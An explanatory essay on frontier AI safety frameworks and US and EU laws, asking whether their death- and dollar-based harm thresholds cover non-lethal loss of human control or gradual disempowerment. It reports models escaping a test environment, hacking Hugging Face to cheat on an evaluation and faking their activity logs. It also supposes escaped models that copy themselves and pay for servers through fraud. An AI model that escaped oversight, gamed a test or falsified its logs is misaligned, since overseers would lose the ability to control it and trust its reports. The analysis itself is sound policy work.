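# Why frontier safety frameworks count casualties but not non-lethal loss of human control

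## What is a safety framework, and what might it fail to count?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for identifying grave risks from its most capable AI models and deciding what to do about them. A "frontier" model is roughly as capable as any that exists at the time. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and at least nine other companies have something similar. Companies handle most AI risks under ordinary policies and reserve the frameworks for a short list of extreme ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sees agreement forming around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people did not intend.

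Whoever draws up such a list has to decide how severe a harm must be to belong on it. When companies and legislators set a numerical threshold, they usually count deaths or dollars. But people could lose control of an AI system, or of the direction of their own society, without mass casualties or financial losses that anyone could calculate. A framework might not count such a loss of control.

### Where the practice came from

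Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace safety frameworks to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the idea. The frameworks were voluntary, and each company chose which dangers to cover and where to set its thresholds.

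A few companies already published safety frameworks before the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. Each was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

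The signatories could define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk, by the safeguards around the model or by the setting of its use. The text gives no number of deaths, dollars or anything else for "severe". At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* already listed a model's ability to evade human oversight as an example of what these might cover, along with help with biological and chemical weapons.

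By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Williams and Freund name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on these frameworks.

The frameworks keep changing, so any description of their contents needs a date. The changes do not always make the promises stricter. In February 2026 Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the old commitment had always had an escape clause. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

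### What a framework decides

Under a safety framework, if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the company must put certain protections in place before going further, even if the model has done no damage. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It gave this as one of two reasons for strengthening its monitoring and security.

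Some frameworks are stricter than others. METR found that nine of the twelve include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

If no threshold in a safety framework refers to a danger, even a real and large one, the framework does not require the company to test for it or to delay a release until the result is known.

### Outcomes, risks and capabilities

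A threshold is a line that a company or regulator sets in advance, and a model that crosses it triggers extra precautions. Thresholds can be based on quite different things.

An outcome threshold refers to harm in the world. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above one billion dollars.

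A risk threshold limits how likely an outcome of a given severity may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the standard example, which comes from aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they sketch a template in which the chance of criminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. When they wrote, no company appeared to have clear limits of this sort.

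A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model meets if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can check for this ability before release, without a real attacker or victim.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capabilities are easier to measure than risk. AI has no long record of failures from which to estimate probabilities, and it can fail in new ways. The Forum also concedes that a capability is only a proxy for risk.

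A proxy has to stand in for something, so companies usually start from an outcome they want to avoid. Vaccine makers know a great deal about viruses, and the same knowledge in a model is a reason to hold it back only because of what someone might do with it. Google DeepMind therefore identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to cause that harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend a more formal version, in which the company decides how much risk is too much, models the pathways from AI to harm, and then works out the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit.

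Anterola and colleagues put the calculation into a formula. For each pathway to harm,

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. The contribution of AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed one time in a hundred and do 10 million dollars of damage each time. The expected harm is 100 million dollars a year. If a model lets them make 2,000 attempts and succeed three times in a hundred, the figure becomes 600 million, and the model has added 500 million. A company with a limit on added harm can now ask which test scores go with an increase of that size, and put its capability threshold there.

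The method requires the analyst to choose a unit for h in advance. If the unit is deaths or dollars, an event that causes neither deaths nor financial losses has an h of zero, so the whole product is zero however likely the event is. The choice of unit can therefore exclude an event that no one has judged harmless.

Actual frameworks are messier than this. Anterola and colleagues criticize companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, gave OpenAI partial credit for putting rough numbers on "severe harm" but objected that the company does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to them. Several companies also set a threshold at AI that automates AI research, which has no casualty figure behind it even in theory. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a danger with no single path to harm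 that could make other risks worse, including loss of control and the concentration of power. For this case, they drop expected harm and propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing. Companies can therefore set a threshold without a death toll when they think a capability is worrying enough, which weakens any claim that frameworks lack thresholds for non-lethal loss of control because thresholds must count deaths.

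### Two things called loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" covers two different misfortunes, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Loss of human control can mean two things. The first is loss of control of a model, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a particular AI system. The second is disempowerment, where people, as individuals or as a society, lose the ability to shape what happens to them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that most writing on the subject is about the AI system and whether anyone can constrain it. They prefer to start with people, and define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can lose that ability whether or not a machine has gained it.

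An AI model can escape the limits set for it without killing anyone. In July 2026, Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) that two OpenAI models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. This was a mild case, well short of what many researchers mean by "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

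Disempowerment could happen in a country where ministries, banks and courts hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and usually right. Every system obeys its operator, and any one of them could be switched off the same day. But after twenty years, the officials who knew how to draft a budget or assess a claim have retired, and the firms that pay most of the tax employ hardly anyone. A government elected on a promise to change course finds that it has no staff who could carry out the change, and not much leverage over those who profit from the current arrangement. People still eat well and live long, but they have lost the ability to change their country's direction, through a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment.

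No model misbehaved in that country, so it helps to distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing influence over the world. Chin and colleagues point out that writers often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how. They also hold that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling every AI system. Still, the two losses can occur together. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irrecoverable loss of control need not end in extinction, but could instead leave humanity completely and permanently marginalised.

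Other researchers define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both scenarios in which people passively cede control and those in which AI systems actively undermine it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive kind as important decisions passing to AI systems because of competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' judgement, which is close to the imaginary country above. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction and cover risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter under systemic risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exclude human disempowerment from their study of loss of control because of its "uncertain nature". When two companies both list "loss of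 control", a reader therefore cannot tell from the label whether they mean the same thing.

### What exactly is missing

Several frameworks address loss of control. In METR's comparison, xAI and Naver, the South Korean internet company, list it by name as a main risk category. Google DeepMind's category for misalignment, meaning AI systems whose aims differ from what people intended, covers models that could undermine human control. Chin and colleagues add Meta, whose 2026 policy addresses loss of control by considering failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems.

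A framework can name a risk without setting a threshold for it. Naver lists loss of control as a risk, but it is not among the nine companies in whose frameworks METR found capability thresholds. When a company does set a threshold for loss of control, the threshold may be based on what a model can do, such as deceive its overseers, while the harm that justifies it is still measured in deaths or money.

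The companies have raised this concern too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that "we must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future." This applies to human disempowerment as much as to models that escape control. But it is a statement of values, and a threshold would have to specify how much loss of agency is too much, how anyone would know, and what the company would then stop doing.

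The narrow question is whether frameworks set a separate threshold for non-lethal loss of control, in either sense, that a model or a situation could cross even if no one died and no money was lost. For the imaginary country, the question is in which of the twenty years, if any, a framework would have required a company to hold something back.

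## How do the companies define the harm they guard against?

A safety framework usually includes a sentence defining how bad an outcome must be before the company will plan around it. This sentence can be easy to miss, and OpenAI's is in a footnote. When the definitions include numbers, those numbers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such a definition in 2023 and have since rewritten it, so it matters which version is current.

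### Which versions are current

OpenAI's definition may soon change again. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it did so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI promised an approach that would extend beyond the current framework and combine monitoring, alignment work and security at every stage of training and deployment. These are all safeguards, and the announcement contains no new definition of severe harm.

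On 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still developing a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November on two new models, keeps the risk categories and levels of April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The April 2025 framework and its definition of harm were therefore still in use in late November 2026.

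Among the other companies, Anthropic was on version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April. Meta has replaced its original Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a revised one that August.

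| Framework | Harm it guards against | Is there a number? | Could an outcome without deaths qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Only through economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 fatalities or 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses in one incident | Yes, as an included case | Through money, and perhaps through manipulation or loss of control |
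| Anthropic, earlier versions | Catastrophe, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Yes, as examples | Mainly through money |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (wording of September 2025) | "Severe" harm | No | Perhaps |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | No | Only through financial loss |
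| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars of damage, from certain kinds of attack | Yes | Only through damage |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety | No | Perhaps, as a matter of national security |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Severe risks to public safety | No | Unclear |

### Why OpenAI has two definitions

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, summarizes OpenAI's first framework, the beta of December 2023, as a process for tracking and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework already counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also counted risks that could lead to the severe harm or death of "many individuals", without specifying how many.

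OpenAI added a casualty threshold in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A footnote defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. That focus led OpenAI to remove persuasion, a risk category in the beta, and handle it outside the framework.

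A year later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the older definition requires 40 times as many victims and 200 times as much financial damage.

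The lower figures come from the law. OpenAI wrote the governance framework to satisfy California's SB 53, the AI transparency law with the threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars, and the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own view of what is most dangerous, and the company notes in the governance framework that this older document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

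A low bar for harm makes some sense in a law that mainly requires companies to publish their procedures and report incidents, because a false alarm creates only some paperwork. A company that promises to halt development when a model crosses a line has reason to set the bar higher, so that it rarely has to stop. But the governance framework also bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. OpenAI therefore has two rules for holding back a model, each with its own definition of harm.

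The definitions also differ in what they count, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. The Preparedness Framework includes grave injuries, while the governance framework's figure covers only fatalities, although SB 53 itself also counts serious injuries. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people and sent thousands to hospital. A similar attack would fall short of 50 fatalities, and whether it met the Preparedness Framework's definition would depend on how many of the injuries were grave.

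The single-incident rule requires the deaths or damage to arise from one event. The Preparedness Framework's definition of harm has no such rule, and its entry on models that can survive and copy themselves adds harms together, referring to illegal activities that "collectively" amount to severe harm. If copies of a model committed 300,000 separate thefts of a million dollars each (these numbers are invented), the total of 300 billion dollars would be severe harm under the supposedly higher bar. Each theft would fall far short of the billion dollars in the lower bar, so the campaign would meet that bar only if OpenAI treated it as one incident.

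### How much work the numbers do

If OpenAI derived its capability thresholds from the harm it wants to prevent, a much lower bar for harm should lower those thresholds. The governance framework would then have to require precautions for a model that could help someone kill 60 people, even if the model could not help anyone kill thousands.

The governance framework sorts models into three tiers of capability, and its thresholds for biology and cyberattacks barely differ from those in the Preparedness Framework. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold, on help for novices, in nearly the same words. The third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold just as closely. To reach it, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general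 instruction.

A 2025 assessment had already objected that OpenAI does not connect its capability thresholds to its figures for severe harm. Together, the two documents support that objection better than either does alone, because the bar for harm changed greatly between them while the capability thresholds stayed the same.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that diseases spread, so nobody can build a test to tell whether a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen would help kill 60 people or 6,000. This reply is weaker for cyberattacks, where the damage varies more smoothly. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, at about $10 billion, which is ten times the lower bar and at most a twentieth of the higher one. A company that took both figures seriously might well want one capability threshold for attacks on the scale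 of NotPetya and another for attacks twenty times as costly.

OpenAI has also set thresholds for a danger that its definition of severe harm does not describe. The Preparedness Framework gives an "associated risk of severe harm" for each capability. For a model that can fully automate AI research, the danger is that new capabilities and risks, including "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself", would appear faster than the company could oversee them. That entry does not mention deaths or financial losses. Presumably OpenAI thinks a model outside human control could kill thousands of people, but the framework does not include this reasoning.

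In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, its first such rating for a model released outside the company. The framework requires stronger security controls at that level. OpenAI therefore already has duties under a threshold not derived from a casualty count, without having revised its definition of severe harm.

### Anthropic drops its numbers

Anthropic's figures used to be almost the same as OpenAI's current ones. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Because these were only examples, other kinds of disaster could in principle have qualified, though readers would have expected them to be of similar size.

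Version 3, from February 2026, has no such figures. As of version 3.4, Anthropic refers to existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. It can decline because it complies with California's law through a separate framework. Like OpenAI, it has one document for regulators and another that sets out its own judgement of what matters most.

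The new wording covers more kinds of harm. It might include global payment systems failing for months, or governments losing the ability to govern, even without mass casualties. But when people do die, the new wording, read literally, seems to set a higher threshold than before. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have matched the old example exactly. It would not threaten humanity's existence, and most attacks of that size would leave global systems standing.

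Anthropic's broader wording is also much harder for an outsider to apply. A journalist can count 50 deaths, and an insurer can estimate a billion dollars in damage. Economists could argue for a long time about whether the 2008 financial crisis "fundamentally destabilized" global systems, even though the crisis is over. Anthropic has to make that judgement in advance, about a model it has an interest in releasing. Someone who wants non-lethal harms to count has reason to welcome the broader wording, but may find it difficult to show that Anthropic has breached it.

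### The other companies

Google DeepMind has added new dangers to its framework without quantifying "severe" harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a category for harmful manipulation, which it linked to expected harm "at severe scale". The same update covered misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Neither danger has to involve a death. The company sets its capability thresholds by working back from severe harm, so their placement depends on what "severe" means. A model that can swing elections may not qualify if the word means mass death, but a less capable model might if it includes lasting damage to a country's politics.

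Meta's definition of harm has shifted towards casualties and financial loss. In its original framework, of February 2025, Meta aimed to prevent catastrophic outcomes, which it described as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. A permanent loss of human control could arguably have fitted that description. The newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework refers to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so it would not cover a loss of control that caused neither. The new wording is not much more precise, because Meta gives no figure for "significant", which might mean ten million dollars to a hospital and ten billion to a government.

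xAI's figures are close to those in the laws. In its 2025 framework, xAI pays particular attention to requests that carry a real risk of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. This definition applies to people who misuse a model. xAI treats loss of control as a separate category and does not apply these figures to it.

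Microsoft and Amazon give no figures. Microsoft is concerned with national security and large-scale risks to public safety, and Amazon with severe risks to public safety. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published in July 2025 similarly covers severe risks to public safety and national security, including loss of control. "National security" may be the broadest term in any of these documents. Governments have applied it to both missile defence and the ownership of ports, and they would probably be alarmed if a ministry could no longer function without a foreign company's AI. The wording could cover that case, but the capabilities Microsoft chose to track suggest that it has weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous systems in mind.

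### Harm without deaths

All the definitions with numbers count financial losses as well as casualties. Under OpenAI's definition, a cyberattack that wiped out 300 billion dollars would be severe harm even if nobody died. The gap in these definitions is therefore limited to outcomes that are bad for reasons other than deaths, injuries or financial losses.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers and pays the rent through small frauds. After a year, its developer still cannot find all the copies. Nobody has died, and the victims have lost a total of $30 million. This harm is far below the thresholds set by OpenAI and xAI, though Meta might call it significant.

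OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to covering non-lethal loss of human control. Its loss-of-control category includes a model that evades its developer's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. But the category falls under a general definition of systemic risk that requires severe harm. The word "including" in that definition suggests that harm can qualify in ways other than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, though OpenAI does not explain what they are.

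Frameworks deal with risks, so a company can also treat the model's escape as grave because of what the copies might do next. Under any of these definitions, an analyst who believed the copies would probably attack a power grid could include the escape, with the deaths from the blackout as the harm. The loss of control would then matter only as a step towards the deaths. If the analyst became convinced that the copies would never hurt anyone, the case for including the escape would disappear, even if nobody could ever switch them off.

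The companies' definitions differ on manipulation. Suppose a government uses a model to mislead voters and wins an election it would have lost. OpenAI's governance framework has a harmful manipulation category that explicitly includes election interference and efforts to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI removed roughly this category from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, then restored it in the governance framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy European law. However, it calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test for the ability beforehand. Google DeepMind would count the stolen election if it judged it severe. Anthropic would probably consider a single election too small.

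None of the definitions clearly covers the imaginary country whose new government could not change course. Its AI systems obey their operators, so they fall outside OpenAI's loss-of-control category. Nobody has deceived the voters, and public safety is excellent.

Anthropic's definition seems the most likely to cover this case, since it has no casualty figure and could apply to many such countries at once. But "destabilization" doesn't describe their situation well, because the arrangement is stable and the new government objects to that stability. To bring the arrangement under the policy, someone would have to argue that it is an existential threat, which depends on whether a catastrophe that everyone survives can be existential.

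## What do the laws count, and does an escape that kills nobody qualify?

Several companies have rewritten their own definitions of severe harm, but they cannot rewrite the definitions in law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models since 2025, and the EU AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which the other two states largely copied, explicitly lists a model's escape from human control, but the escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could also lead to mass casualties or vast damage. The EU's definitions set no numerical threshold for casualties or damage, and they mention fundamental rights and society as a whole.

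### Three cases to try on them

Case A is the Hugging Face breach of summer 2026, in which two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, broke out of a test of their hacking skills to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its models. OpenAI might have stopped it sooner. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run.

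The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, but its political consequences were larger. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and earn rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a separate incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

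OpenAI also called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier opposed the law.

In Case B, which is hypothetical, a defence minister and a dozen allies take over the government of a democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of thousands of officials, many of whom might refuse, but here AI systems do their work. The new rulers cancel the next election. Nobody fires a shot, trade continues, and the models do exactly what the plotters tell them to.

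Case C is the imaginary country whose ministries, banks and courts handed their decisions to AI over twenty years, until no elected government could take them back. For simplicity, we assume that cases B and C happen within each law's jurisdiction.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" by several conditions, all of which must hold.

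The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and arise from a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. It can qualify before anyone has died. The statute does not specify how likely the harm must be, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths might or might not be "material".

The risk must also be that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, so stolen data might count, but a fall in share value does not, however large.

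The statute also requires the harm to come from a single incident, but it does not define "incident." For escapes, a lot depends on where an incident ends. Suppose an escaped model disrupts ambulance dispatch in twenty cities over a year, and four people in each city are seriously injured. Counted separately, each disruption falls far below the threshold, but if the whole escape is one incident, it has 80 victims and qualifies. Treating the escape as one incident seems reasonable here, because a model might evade control once and do harm for a long time afterwards, but no court has had to choose between the two readings.

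Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

So the legislature deliberately included loss of control in the law. The opening findings mention it alongside hacking and biological attacks as a possible source of catastrophe. But evasion is only one of the routes to harm, and the harm must still reach the required size. As under the companies' definitions, a model that nobody could ever shut down would not qualify if everyone was confident it would stay harmless.

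In practice few people would be so confident, so the definition is wider than it first appears. The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they manage such risks from models used inside the company, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use. OpenAI's test was internal use, so if the danger that led to case A could foreseeably lead to mass harm, the company had to consider it beforehand.

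The definition also covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A smaller model could escape and kill a thousand people without meeting the definition, although SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

### Incidents that a company must report

SB 53 has a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

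Some entries on this list require only one victim. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it injures someone. So does the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, if someone is injured or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true is also reportable, but only if it reaches 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage.

Only one kind of reportable incident requires no injury or damage. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes a casualty and damage threshold, so a model that deceives its developer and escapes is reportable if the episode shows that a disaster of that size has become more likely.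 The company has no duty to report an escape that involves no deception until somebody gets hurt.

Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to case A in July and found every part of the deception clause uncertain. Public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest part to judge, because most improvements in AI make models potentially more dangerous, and this breach was far from causing mass injury.

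The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the incident. It found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Faking a log is a fairly plain way to deceive whoever monitors it. The argument for catastrophic risk is also stronger than the small amount of damage suggests. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which are two of the three listed routes to catastrophe, and only the size of the harm fell short. A lawyer for OpenAI could still answer that reading stolen test answers tells us little about whether a model would cause a billion dollars of damage.

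By then, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services had already testified, at a hearing on 10 August, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable as a general rule, since even a stolen laptop is a cybersecurity incident. But the public learned about this hack from the two companies, and METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to cover 18 days and not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either, according to Mission Local.

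Arnold and Llerena object that governments require incident reports to find out whether a model has become more dangerous, but SB 53 requires a company to report only once it already knows that the model has. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm, and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) likewise wants the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

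### A duty that does not depend on harm

A large developer can also break SB 53 without any incident, by failing to comply with its own published framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported such a complaint against OpenAI from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group alleged that it had not.

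If the complaint is right, a company can be liable over loss of control even when no loss of control has occurred. That would give the voluntary frameworks more legal force than their name implies. A company that added a threshold for non-lethal loss of control would be making a promise the state might enforce, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The company's lawyers could argue, however, that the statute defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks only.

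Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53 after the hack by pointing out that the law was designed to be updated. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Changing any part of the definition of catastrophic risk, such as the 50 victims, the billion dollars or the single-incident rule, would take a new act of the legislature.

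Newsom has acted on some of this through an order on 18 September that directs state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Experts will consider independent audits and a way to shut models off, but the order does not yet require a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). A shutoff requirement would address whether people can still stop a model, regardless of what the model has done.

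### New York uses the same definitions

New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damages, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced this with California's definition. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 50-victim and billion-dollar thresholds, single-incident rule and three routes as California's law. Its list of critical safety incidents also matches California's, and Illinois's SB 315 uses that list too.

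New York is stricter than California about reporting and enforcement. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, says companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. The clock also starts once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for certainty. Penalties rise to three million dollars for repeat violations. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, which its Californian counterpart lacks.

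None of this applies until 1 January 2027. An incident like case A would then raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk as it does in California, with less time to resolve them. The department might help by using its rule-making power to explain when an escape shows an increased risk, but it could not easily remove the 50-victim threshold, because that is part of a definition in the statute.

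### The EU counts rights and society

The EU AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU's market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The Act's explanatory recitals give harm to democratic processes as an example, and also mention models that copy themselves and problems keeping models aligned with what people intend.

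Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and must report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
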